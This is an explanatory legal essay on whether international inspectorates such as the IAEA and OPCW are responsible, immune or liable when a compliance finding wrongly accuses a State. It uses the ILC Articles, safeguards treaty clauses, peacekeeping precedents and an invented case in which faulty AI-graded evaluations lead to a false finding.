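# Legal responsibility and immunity of international organizations for erroneous verification findings

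## How an inspection result becomes an accusation against a State

Inspectorates run by international organizations check what governments do with nuclear material, chemical weapons and other things they have promised to limit. Other governments rely on the results when they decide whether to trade with a State, impose sanctions on it or treat it as a threat. An inspectorate that wrongly reports that a State has broken an agreement can therefore do great harm to an innocent State, and international law determines who must answer for the error.

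Most of the practice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that verifies that States do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has handled more cases of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, according to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015).

### The organization, its staff and its members

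The *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* define an international organization as a body set up by treaty or another instrument of international law, with its own legal personality. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, completed the 67 articles in 2011. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December and annexed them to a resolution, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, an article by a legal officer in the Commission's secretariat. The Draft Articles are not a treaty, and they bind an organization only so far as they restate rules that already bind it.

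Legal personality means that the organization holds rights and owes duties in its own name. The IAEA makes treaties itself, including safeguards agreements, under which it verifies a State's nuclear material. These agreements are usually between the State and the Agency, and if the Agency breaks one, the breach is in the first place the Agency's, not its members'. Similarly, Article XIV of the IAEA Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, allows the Board to borrow money without making the members liable for the loans. But the members pay the Agency's administrative expenses, including safeguards costs, on a scale they fix together.

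The organization's secretariat is its permanent staff, and its governing body is a group of member States. The inspectorate, which checks compliance, belongs to the secretariat; in the IAEA it is the Department of Safeguards. Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, but the Director General works under the control of the Board of Governors, the governing body that deals with compliance. The Board's 35 member States have one vote each and decide most matters by simple majority, and their governors speak for their governments.

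The IAEA's secretariat and its Board of Governors can each reach a finding, which is a formal conclusion on a State's compliance. The secretariat's finding is technical, while the Board's has political and legal effects. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, argues that confusing the two damages the Agency's standing as a neutral verifier. Some of the confusion is deliberate. Findlay reports that member States sometimes write "the Agency" to put responsibility on the secretariat without naming it, and that the secretariat sometimes uses the same word to protect itself politically. The choice of word matters in law because of attribution, the rule that treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of an organization or State. Staff and Board both belong to the Agency, but each State that votes on the Board is also a legal person with conduct of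 its own.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the State to remedy any non-compliance it finds, and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In practice, there are several additional points at which someone decides whether to take a result further.

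A case may start with a discrepancy at a nuclear plant. Inspectors first try to resolve it on site with the operator or the State's officials. If they fail, they brief a section head in Vienna, who reports to the division director and to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. Findlay explains that inspectors are no longer the only source of evidence. Analysts combine their results with satellite images, open sources and intelligence from member States, and a "red team" occasionally double-checks the conclusion.

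The Statute does not mention the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, but in practice that official decides whether a case is credible enough to take to the Director General. The judgment can be a close one. In North Korea, the gap between what the State had declared and what inspectors first found was 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. The inspector Olli Heinonen wanted to take the case to the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected that more undeclared material existed and North Korea had been less than forthcoming. Safeguards staff debated the case at length before they told the Director General.

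The Director General's formal role is only to forward the report, but Directors General have often tried to settle matters quietly first, by calling in the State's ambassador, writing to a minister or flying to the capital. Findlay says they do this to spare the State embarrassment over an innocent breach, and to spare the Agency embarrassment if the secretariat has made a mistake. Some errors are probably resolved at this stage, before the State has any public accusation to complain about.

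When the Director General takes a case to the Board, the secretariat usually submits a written report, and safeguards experts brief the governors on the technical detail. Since 2003 the secretariat has not considered itself bound to use the word "non-compliance" in these reports, so the Board decides whether to apply the term. Iran later argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in 2006, because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the safeguards department, rejects this argument in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, pointing out that the Director General's 2003 report described breaches of Iran's "obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, which amounts to reporting non-compliance.

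The Board normally makes its finding by resolution. On 12 June 2025 it adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities constituted non-compliance. In the same resolution, the Board postponed deciding when to report this to the Security Council. It voted to send the report fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026). In a speech published by the UK Government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments that proposed the September resolution called the reporting duty mandatory and acknowledged that the Board had deferred it several times. Both statements are tenable because, as Goldschmidt notes,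 the Statute obliges the Board to report a finding but sets no deadline.

Journalists usually call this last step a "referral", but Findlay prefers the Statute's word, "report", because the Board stays involved in the case. The Board's report on Iran does not itself impose new sanctions, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out, and Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto further measures in the Council. After the 2006 report, however, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In 2004, the Board reported Libya "for information purposes only", and the Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation.

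A State can stop selling goods to the accused State based on the finding alone, without waiting for the Council. If that breaks a trade treaty, it may try to defend the stoppage as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in response to another party's wrongful act.

### No agreed meaning of non-compliance

The IAEA Statute does not define non-compliance, and the word does not appear in the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which States without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fisher and Mayhew report in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* that the secretariat's draft referred to compliance, but that the reference was removed after consultations with member States. The IAEA's glossary, which has no legal status, defines non-compliance almost circularly as a violation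 of the safeguards agreement.

The Board has therefore decided case by case. By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight States to it for violations. The Board declared six of them to be in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria), but not Egypt or South Korea. South Korea had failed to declare uranium enrichment and plutonium separation experiments. Goldschmidt regards both exceptions as unfortunate precedents, and the South Korean one as at least partly political. Findlay is less troubled by the looseness of the term "non-compliance" and doubts that a careful definition would settle the marginal cases. Fisher and Mayhew also see some use in keeping the term broad, since the cases reported so far have differed so much.

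The flexibility is convenient for the Board, but an accused State has difficulty showing that a finding was wrong when there is no fixed test for it to meet. It also leads outsiders to read too much into the result. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme. The Board may be right to find a State in non-compliance for keeping inspectors out, even if the State has diverted nothing.

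### Four questions that people often confuse

A State that complains of a false accusation may be asking any of four questions, which can have different answers: whether the finding was wrong, whether it was unlawful, whether anyone can be sued over it, or whether anyone will pay.

Whether a finding was wrong is a question of fact, which a fresh sample or a second inspection may settle without legal analysis.

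An error is unlawful under international law only if the conduct behind it is attributable to a State or organization and breaches an international obligation that State or organization owes. Such conduct is called an internationally wrongful act. A mistake is not automatically a breach, because an inspector can follow every procedure and still get a false reading from a faulty instrument. A State or organization that commits an internationally wrongful act bears responsibility for it, which includes a duty to repair the harm.

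Immunity protects an organization from the jurisdiction of national courts, so a judge may have to dismiss a lawsuit without deciding whether the organization acted lawfully. Staff and experts have functional immunity, which covers what they say and do in their official capacity. The organization can waive immunity in a particular case, but the claimant still needs a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the dispute.

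Liability is the duty to pay for damage. It can follow from a wrongful act, but a treaty, a contract or national law can also require payment where nobody acted unlawfully. Since members fund the IAEA, compensation for a false accusation would probably come largely from their contributions, including those of the accused State if it is a member.

Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), covers findings by the Board in Article 19 and the immunities of the Agency and its inspectors in Article 10. Article 17 leaves claims for damage from safeguards to international law, without saying when the Agency would be liable. Article 22 provides for binding arbitration but excludes disputes about findings under Article 19. Even with proof that such a finding was wrong, Iran could not take the dispute to arbitration under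 the agreement.

### The invented case of State A

No inspectorate yet has comparable powers over artificial intelligence. The case of State A is invented to test how existing law would treat an error by such an inspectorate.

An agreement limits AI models above a certain capability threshold. To check compliance, the inspectorate uses an automated AI evaluation, a test of a model that is run and graded mainly by other AI systems, and treats the result as evidence. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, test State A's model and report a breach. The secretariat forwards the report, and the governing body adopts a finding against State A. Three States then halt shipments of computer chips to State A for 90 days, at a cost of $400 million. A retest shows that the grading was faulty and that State A had complied with the agreement.

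The finding here was plainly wrong, and the dispute is over who should answer for it and how. Some argue that the organization must answer for its own errors because it has its own legal personality and duties. Defenders of immunity reply that lawsuits would threaten inspectors' independence, and that the organization's political bodies should correct a wrong finding. Others would instead hold the States involved responsible for their own part in adopting the finding or acting on it.

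## The case that the organization must answer for its own errors

The case for holding the organization responsible starts from its separate legal personality. An organization that can make treaties and bring claims in its own name should also answer in its own name when it breaks its obligations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, took the first step towards this view in 1949, and the 2011 Articles set it out in detail.

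### From rights to duties

In September 1948, assassins in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could bring an international claim when one of its agents suffered an injury. In its *Reparation for Injuries* opinion of 1949, the Court answered that it could, because the UN was an international legal person. The Court added that while a State has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, the UN has only those that follow from the tasks its founding documents give it, expressly or by implication, and from how it has carried them out.

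In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2011) reads the opinion as favouring an "objective" personality, which exists whether or not a particular State has recognized it. An accused State could therefore hold an organization responsible without having joined or recognized it.

The UN was the claimant in the 1949 case, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when a State claims against the UN. Two later advisory opinions come closer to that question. In 1980, in a dispute over the World Health Organization's regional office in Egypt, the Court described organizations as "bound by any obligations incumbent upon them" under general international law, their constitutions and their treaties. The second opinion, from 1999, concerned a UN human rights expert whom companies had sued in Malaysia over remarks in a magazine. The Court treated immunity and compensation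 as separate questions and added that the UN "may be required to bear responsibility" for damage that its agents cause in their official capacity.

The 1999 case resembles a false accusation by an inspectorate, since the alleged damage came from an official's words. But it is not a precedent for compensation, because the Court gave all three opinions as legal advice and did not find in any of them that an organization owed anyone money.

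### Two elements, and no general requirement of fault

Under Article 3 of the 2011 Articles, an organization is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 4 defines such an act as conduct that is attributable to the organization and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an omission, so an organization could be responsible for failing to correct a report that it had an obligation to correct. The obligation can come from a treaty or any other source of international law that applies to the organization.

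The International Law Commission distinguishes primary rules, which set out an organization's obligations, from secondary rules, which determine when it has breached one and the legal consequences. The Articles contain only secondary rules, and the commentary warns against reading any particular obligation into them, so they do not settle whether the inspectorate owed State A an accurate result. State A would have to find that duty in the agreement, in the organization's founding treaty or in general international law.

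Neither element in Article 4 mentions intent or negligence, and neither does the corresponding rule for States, Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Fault is required only if the obligation itself requires it. The commentary takes the same approach to damage. A breach can occur without any material loss, unless the particular obligation makes such loss a condition of breach.

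Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains both types of obligation. Article 5 requires the Agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a secret leaks despite every precaution, the Agency has probably still met this obligation. The same article forbids the Agency to pass on information from its safeguards work to any State, organization or person, with limited exceptions for the Board, staff who need the information, and summaries that the Board and the States concerned agree to publish. If an official accidentally sent a file to the wrong embassy, the Agency would probably be in breach, however careful the official had been.

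The absence of a general fault requirement helps an accused State in practice. The State rarely sees the secretariat's working papers, so it would struggle to prove which analyst was careless and how. It can more easily compare what the organization did with what the treaty required. This advantage disappears if the treaty requires only reasonable care, because the State must then prove carelessness.

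### Whose conduct counts as the organization's

Not everyone who works for an inspectorate is on its payroll. Article 6 attributes to the organization whatever its organs and agents do in performing their functions, regardless of rank. An organ is any person or body that has this status under the organization's rules. Article 2(d) defines an agent as any other person or entity that the organization has charged with carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions. The definition comes from the 1949 opinion, in which the Court took the word "in the most liberal sense" and included people who were unpaid or temporary. In a 1989 opinion on the immunities of UN experts, the Court again looked at the nature of a person's mission, not their administrative position.

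The International Law Commission considers the difference between organs and agents irrelevant to attribution. A State therefore need not show whether the secretariat or the Board made a mistake in order to attribute it to the IAEA. The State may need to show this to prove a breach, because the two bodies have different duties and an error may breach the duties of one but not the other.

Article 6 applies the organization's rules to determine who has which function, and under Article 2(b) those rules include established practice. The Deputy Director General for Safeguards therefore acts for the Agency when screening cases, even though this function rests on practice and not on the IAEA Statute. Under the commentary, a person may, in exceptional circumstances, have a function even without a basis in the rules.

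An outside laboratory that analyses samples at an inspectorate's request would fit the definition of an agent. A government that volunteers intelligence probably would not, because the organization has not given it a task. But if the secretariat relies on false intelligence and repeats it in a report, both the reliance and the report are the organization's own conduct.

#### Staff on loan from governments

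States sometimes lend officials to organizations. If the State fully releases an official, the general rule in Article 6 attributes the official's conduct to the organization alone. If the official still acts partly for the State, Article 7 attributes the conduct to the organization if the organization has "effective control" over it.

The rule comes mainly from peacekeeping, where States keep the power to discipline and prosecute the soldiers they send. Attribution depends on who in fact controlled the particular act. The International Law Commission gives the example of the UN operation in Somalia in the 1990s. A commission of inquiry found that several national contingents there persistently sought orders from their home authorities before carrying out those of the UN commander. The International Law Commission thought it would be difficult to attribute their conduct to the UN in such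 circumstances.

Courts have not always applied the test consistently. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of the NATO-led force in Kosovo to the UN because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". The Commission doubts this reasoning in its commentary, since ultimate control hardly implies a role in the act itself. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, came closer to the Commission's test in *Al-Jedda*, when it found that British troops who had detained a man in Iraq were not under the UN's effective command and control. The European Court later also attributed his detention to the United Kingdom.

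Dutch courts disagreed about who was responsible for the conduct of the Dutch UN battalion during the massacre at Srebrenica. The District Court of The Hague attributed the conduct to the UN. The Hague Court of Appeal applied the effective control test and held the Netherlands responsible.

For an inspectorate, the test would be who directed the analysis. A borrowed analyst who follows the inspectorate's methods and answers to its managers acts for the organization. If the analyst's home government dictated the conclusion, the analyst's conduct could be attributed to that government. It could also be attributed to both the government and the organization, which the commentary accepts as possible but uncommon.

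An organization and a lending State can agree in advance on who will pay. Under the UN's model agreement for military contingents, the UN is liable to third parties but can recover the money from the contributing State in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Such an agreement binds only its parties, so it cannot take away any right the injured State has against whichever of them is responsible under the general rules.

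#### Officials who break the rules, and work by outsiders

Under Article 8, an official's conduct is the organization's if the official acted in an official capacity and within the organization's overall functions, even if the official had no authority for the act or acted against orders. This leaves the organization little room to argue that an official who ignored instructions did not act on its behalf. If an inspector skips a compulsory second test and sends an unconfirmed result to headquarters, the organization cannot disown the result on the ground that its manual required the second test.

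The 2001 rule for States has no equivalent reference to overall functions, because States have general powers while organizations have only those their members give them. The rules do not cover purely private conduct, so an organization is not responsible if an inspector on holiday spreads a rumour about a government.

Article 9 attributes outsiders' conduct to the organization to the extent that the organization acknowledges and adopts it as its own. If a governing body received a private institute's analysis of satellite images and formally adopted it as the organization's assessment, the analysis would count as the organization's conduct, even though the institute had never worked for it. Merely citing the analysis among other evidence would probably not be enough.

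### What the IAEA accepted in its safeguards agreements

The IAEA agreed to a form of responsibility long before the Commission wrote its Articles. Article 17 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which entered into force in May 1974, is headed "International responsibility". It says that claims by either party against the other for damage resulting from the implementation of safeguards "shall be settled in accordance with international law". The only exception is damage from a nuclear incident, for which Article 16 requires Iran to give the IAEA and its officials whatever protection against third-party liability its own nationals have.

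The clause follows the IAEA's model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, so many other States have accepted the same arrangement. The clause weakens the argument that an inspectorate is by nature a neutral observer against which nobody can have a claim. The Agency and the States it inspects foresaw that safeguards could cause damage and named the Agency as a possible respondent. They also chose international law as the standard, rather than the law of the inspected State or the Agency's internal rules. Because these commitments are in a binding treaty, they apply whether or not the 2011 Articles become a treaty.

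Under Article 17, however, a State must still show that international law requires compensation, which will normally mean proving a breach. It is also uncertain whether the article covers findings by the Board. Sampling, measuring and analysing are plainly part of implementing safeguards, but the Agency could argue that a Board finding is a separate political act, which the agreement deals with in Article 19 under a different heading. Iran could reply that verifying non-diversion is the whole purpose of safeguards, and that a finding on whether the Agency can do so is part of implementing them. It could add that the parties excluded nuclear incidents by name and could have excluded findings in the same way. Article 22 excludes disputes over such findings from arbitration, but that does not settle whether a finding was lawful.

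### When special rules replace the general ones

Under Article 64, the 2011 Articles do not apply where special rules of international law govern the same question. These can include the organization's own rules, but only between the organization and its members. A treaty creating an inspectorate could therefore require proof of gross negligence or cap compensation, and those terms would replace the general rules for the States that accepted them.

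The International Law Commission calls this provision particularly important because organizations differ so much in their powers, size and procedures. The provision also considerably weakens the case for responsibility. States that want a well-protected inspectorate can write the protection into its founding treaty, and an accused member may then have given up much of its claim in advance. An organization's rules do not by themselves bind non-members, so a State outside the organization could have a stronger claim over a false report than a member would, provided it could identify an obligation the organization owed it.

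### The Congo settlements

The best-known case of an organization paying for damage on a large scale comes from peacekeeping. The UN sent a force to the Congo in 1960, and foreign residents later claimed compensation for harm its personnel had done. The UN settled with the governments of Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Under the 1965 agreement with Belgium, it paid a lump sum of $1.5 million.

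In a 2004 memorandum, the UN's Legal Counsel wrote that an act of a peacekeeping force is in principle an act of the UN, and that if the act breaches an international obligation, the UN is responsible and owes compensation. According to the International Law Commission, the memorandum sums up the UN's practice in the Congo, Cyprus and later operations. In a report on peacekeeping finances, the Secretary-General described the principle of State responsibility as "widely accepted to be applicable to international organizations".

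The settlements show that an organization can accept claims from States, pay them out of its own funds and continue to function. They are weaker evidence of a legal duty. In a comment to the Commission, the UN Secretariat said it had maintained the principle of UN responsibility towards third parties in peacekeeping for several reasons, "notably political". If an organization pays partly for political reasons, its payments do not prove that it believed the law required them. The Commission also notes that some of the practice it uses on attribution concerns civil liability and not internationally wrongful acts. It still considers such practice relevant where it reflects a general understanding of how acts are attributed.

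The harm in the Congo was also more direct. Soldiers who damage a house cause the loss themselves, whereas an inspectorate's report does most of its damage through the decisions of other governments. The Congo agreements therefore give much stronger support for attributing conduct to the organization, and for the principle that it should pay, than for a particular claim over a false finding.

### Thin practice and borrowed rules

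Critics argue that the Articles rest on too little practice and adopt rules designed for States. The International Law Commission concedes much of the first point in its general commentary. Practice is recent, organizations seldom go before courts or arbitrators, and neither they nor States are keen to publish their correspondence about claims. Several of the Articles are therefore closer to progressive development (proposals for new law) than to codification of existing law. The Commission accepts that they do not necessarily yet have the same authority as the corresponding rules for States.

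Supporters can reply that claims against organizations are rare partly because there are few places to bring them. The International Law Commission noted in 2016 that organizations cannot be parties to contentious cases before the ICJ and that arbitration has produced little practice. The small number of judgments is therefore poor evidence that organizations owe nothing, but it does not establish a duty either. A tribunal deciding whether a particular article was already binding law would look for practice that may not exist.

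National and regional courts have used the Articles mostly in cases against States. In *Behrami and Saramati*, *Al-Jedda* and the Srebrenica judgments discussed above, the judges asked whether conduct was attributable to the UN mainly to decide whether a State had to answer for it. These decisions give Article 7 some authority as a test of attribution and show how judges disagree about its meaning, but none of them held an organization liable.

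Article 3 of the 2011 text illustrates the charge of copying. The first article of the 2001 text makes a State responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, and Article 3 is identical except that "international organization" replaces "State". The Commission replies that it considered each issue separately and kept a State rule only where it had reasons to. It sees the principles in Articles 3 and 4 as applying to any legal person that commits a wrongful act.

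The Commission did leave out the rules on insurrections, which presuppose control of territory, and the rule that a State's internal law can never make a wrongful act lawful. An organization's rules may themselves be part of international law, so they can affect whether the organization has committed a breach against one of its members.

The objection seems strongest where the Articles deal with matters that few organizations will face, such as self-defence. It is much weaker against Articles 3 and 4, which a wrongly accused State would need first. Denying those two altogether would mean accepting that an organization can sign a treaty, break it and incur no responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's 1980 opinion or with Article 17 of the safeguards agreements. The detailed attribution rules are more open to argument, and Article 7 is the most contested of them in court.

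### Fifteen years without a treaty

The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2002 and appointed the Italian lawyer Giorgio Gaja as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. He wrote eight reports between 2003 and 2011. According to the Commission's guide to its work, organizations sent comments in several rounds, starting in 2004, and the Commission adopted a first version of 66 articles in 2009. It revised them after further comments and completed the text in 2011. It recommended that the General Assembly take note of the Articles and consider a treaty later.

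The UN General Assembly did the first of these in resolution 66/100, *Responsibility of international organizations*, adopted without a vote on 9 December 2011. The resolution commended the Articles to governments and organizations but did not decide their future status. The Assembly has returned to the subject every three years since 2014. Its 2020 resolution described the subject as "of major importance" to relations between States and organizations, although only 14 delegations had spoken in that year's debate.

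The Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, held its most detailed recent discussion in October 2023. The United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations*, a summary of the session, records statements from 19 speakers, some on behalf of groups of States. A number of delegations recalled that organizations have legal personality and can therefore be responsible for violating their obligations. Several delegations saw the text as largely a proposal for new law, while others believed it reflected customary law, the unwritten rules that States follow because they consider them binding.

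Delegations were equally divided over whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. Supporters wanted legal certainty and accountability. Opponents pointed to the lack of practice, and several objected that the Articles did not represent a consensus, according to the United Nations' press release on the debate, *Addressing Responsibility of International Organizations, Sixth Committee Speakers Argue over Codifying Draft*. Some delegations wanted to settle the future of the 2001 articles on State responsibility first, which could take a long time. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, a record of the autumn 2025 session, shows that the Committee set up a working group on whether those articles should become a treaty 24 years after the Commission finished them.

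The 2023 resolution left the subject undecided, but it invited States to hold informal talks between sessions and asked the Secretary-General to update his compilation of court decisions that refer to the Articles. Only four governments (Mali, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States) had sent written submissions for the 2023 session.

The subject returned to the Assembly's provisional agenda in 2026, and the United Nations' *Programme of work* for the Sixth Committee set aside 21 October for the debate. The Committee's 2026 page on the subject, *Responsibility of international organizations*, lists only one report for that session, the updated compilation (A/81/83). Until States agree on a treaty, a wrongly accused State can cite the Articles as evidence of the law, but it must persuade a tribunal that each article it relies on reflects a rule that already binds the organization.

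## The case for immunity and political correction

Defenders of immunity can accept that an organization is responsible for its wrongful acts, but they object to national courts judging its findings. In their view, inspectors must be able to report what they find without fear of lawsuits, and the member States should correct any errors through the organization's governing body.

### Why inspectors may need protection from courts

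Inspectors work on the territory of the State they are checking, and its government may influence the local courts. If those courts could hear claims about an inspection report, a government that disliked the report could encourage a prosecutor or a friendly company to bring a claim. The ICJ recognized this danger in its 1949 opinion, explaining that UN agents can do their work properly only if they can count on the organization's protection.

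Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspectors' independence by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government and forbidding governments to try to influence them. Defenders of immunity can argue that these rules would achieve little if a government could put the same pressure on inspectors through a lawsuit.

Lawsuits would also discourage false accusations much more than missed violations. A false accusation has an obvious victim, with a large loss and the money to hire lawyers. If an inspector misses a secret weapons programme, the danger is spread over many countries and nobody is likely to sue. Staff who feared being sued only for false accusations would probably report fewer suspicions, including correct ones. An inspector who risked paying damages might, for example, not have pursued the 60-gram discrepancy in North Korea.

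There are also practical objections to allowing lawsuits. Companies that lost business because of a finding could sue in several countries, whose courts might reach opposite conclusions about the same laboratory sample. To defend itself, the organization might have to reveal another State's industrial secrets, or intelligence that a member had supplied in confidence.

These arguments are strong against lawsuits in the accused State's own courts, and strongest when the defendant is an individual inspector. They are much weaker against review by an independent international tribunal, which the accused State would not control and which could hear secret evidence in private. Anyone who wants to exempt findings from review by any tribunal must therefore show that governing bodies can correct errors well enough.

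### Correction by the governing body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a more detailed procedure than the IAEA. Under Article VIII of the Convention, its secretariat first consults the State concerned and reports only the doubts it cannot resolve to the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 States. The Council then consults the State again and can ask it to correct the situation within a set time. If the Council considers further action necessary, it can inform all member States or take the matter to the Conference, in which every member has a seat. It takes particularly grave and urgent cases directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

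The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, while the IAEA Board decides most matters by simple majority. The Conference oversees both the Council and the secretariat, so an accused State can appeal to a wider group of governments.

The inspected State can also take some steps to prevent an error. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, it can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, although it cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of an inspection. It can check the team's equipment on arrival and exclude items that lack the proper approval. Its representatives can accompany the inspectors on site.

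A governing body has some advantages over a court. It can ask the secretariat to re-examine the evidence and tell every member that a suspicion has proved unfounded. For a State that mainly wants its trade restored, a quick public correction may be worth more than damages awarded several years later.

But the governments that would correct a finding are the ones that adopted it, and some of them may have pressed for the accusation. The two-thirds rule makes it harder to accuse a State, but withdrawing an accusation would probably need 28 votes too. Article VIII entitles the accused State to consultations, but not to a correction or compensation.

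### The layers of protection

The *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) set the pattern. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), now circulated as INFCIRC/9/Rev.2, uses similar wording. Article 10 of Iran's safeguards agreement applies the relevant parts of the IAEA text to safeguards work.

#### The organization and its property

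The UN and the IAEA have immunity from "every form of legal process" unless they expressly waive it in a particular case. The treaties that grant this immunity make no exception for carelessness or serious harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention is worded more narrowly. It gives the OPCW the immunities "necessary for the exercise of its functions" and leaves the details to separate agreements with States, so a claimant has more room to argue about which immunities are necessary.

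The UN and the IAEA have protection for their property that is separate from their immunity from suit. Governments and courts may not search, confiscate or otherwise interfere with their assets, wherever they are and whoever holds them. A waiver of immunity from suit does not extend to the enforcement of a judgment. If the IAEA agreed to let a court hear a claim and then lost, the claimant could not seize the Agency's bank account and would have to rely on the Agency to pay.

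The organizations' archives are also inviolable, so no court can order an organization to hand over the laboratory records behind a finding. For a wrongly accused State, this may be as serious an obstacle as immunity from suit.

#### Staff, inspectors and government representatives

All IAEA staff except local workers on hourly rates are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Inspectors on duty have further protection as far as their work requires it, including immunity from arrest and from seizure of their baggage and papers. Outside experts on missions for the Agency have similar protection, and their immunity for official words and acts continues after the mission ends.

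OPCW inspectors have the immunities of diplomats while they are in the inspected State, and they remain immune for their official acts after they leave. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015), an article on the OPCW's legal position, finds that the organization has protected its immunities with almost no legal conflicts, despite its intrusive inspections. This suggests that States can tolerate the arrangement, but also that courts have hardly tested it.

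The governors who vote on the IAEA Board are also immune for their official words and acts, but not against their own governments.

#### The head of the organization

The IAEA's Director General and Deputy Directors General have the full immunities of diplomatic envoys, which also cover most private matters. The two officials who decide whether a safeguards case reaches the Board therefore both have this protection.

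The extra protection makes little difference in a lawsuit about a finding, because a finding is an official act and ordinary staff immunity already covers it. It matters more if a government tries to punish the organization's head through an unrelated charge, such as a tax offence or a traffic accident. Iranian threats to prosecute the IAEA's Director General show that the risk of retaliation is real.

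### Who may waive immunity

Who can waive immunity depends on whose immunity it is, but the court hearing the claim cannot waive it in any of these cases.

| Who is immune | Who may waive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The UN or the IAEA | The organization itself | In a particular case, and only expressly |
| UN staff and experts | The Secretary-General | When immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the UN's interests |
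| The UN Secretary-General | The Security Council | The 1946 Convention sets no separate test |
| IAEA staff and experts | "The Agency" | The same test as for UN staff, applied to the Agency's interests |
| OPCW inspectors | The OPCW's Director-General | When immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the Convention's implementation |
| Governors on the IAEA Board | Their own governments | When immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not defeat its purpose |

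The UN and IAEA texts describe waiving staff immunity as both a right and a duty when the conditions are met. The duty is weakened because the organization itself judges whether they are met. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides only that the Director-General "may" waive an inspector's immunity. The IAEA agreement does not specify who decides whether to waive the Director General's own immunity, though the Board would be the obvious candidate.

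A State that suspects abuse can also use the procedure in the IAEA agreement, which starts with consulting the Agency. If consultation fails and they agree on no other method, the question goes to the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. If the Court finds an abuse, the State may withhold the immunity that the Agency abused, but it must not stop the Agency from performing its main functions. An honest mistake in a report would probably not count as abuse.

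### An organization that is not liable for leaks

For breaches of confidentiality, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes beyond immunity from suit and removes the organization's liability. Paragraph 22 of the Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by members of its secretariat. The organization cannot restore that liability by waiving its immunity.

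The exclusion covers "any" breach, so it appears to apply even if an inspector sells a company's secrets. The Director-General must discipline staff who break the rules, and in serious cases may waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a State and the organization. The victim can therefore obtain an investigation, and perhaps see the person responsible punished, but cannot recover the loss from the OPCW.

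The clause does not mention false findings. A defender of immunity could argue that an organization that is not liable for a deliberate leak can hardly be liable for an honest scientific error. An accused State would reply that the drafters knew how to exclude liability and did so only for breaches of confidentiality. The State's reading fits the text better, but it does not create a right to compensation. The State would still have to show that the finding broke an obligation the OPCW owed it.

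### A UN expert on trial in Kuala Lumpur

The Malaysian case behind the ICJ's 1999 opinion best illustrates what defenders of immunity fear. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an unpaid expert who investigated complaints and reported to the UN Commission on Human Rights. In November 1995 a British magazine, *International Commercial Litigation*, quoted him in an article on the Malaysian courts. He said one case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", but added that he had not finished investigating it.

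Four defamation lawsuits followed. The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) records that two companies claimed 30 million ringgit each in the first. The other three suits were for 60 million, 100 million and 60 million ringgit. The claims against him totaled 280 million ringgit, or about $112 million at the exchange rates the UN used.

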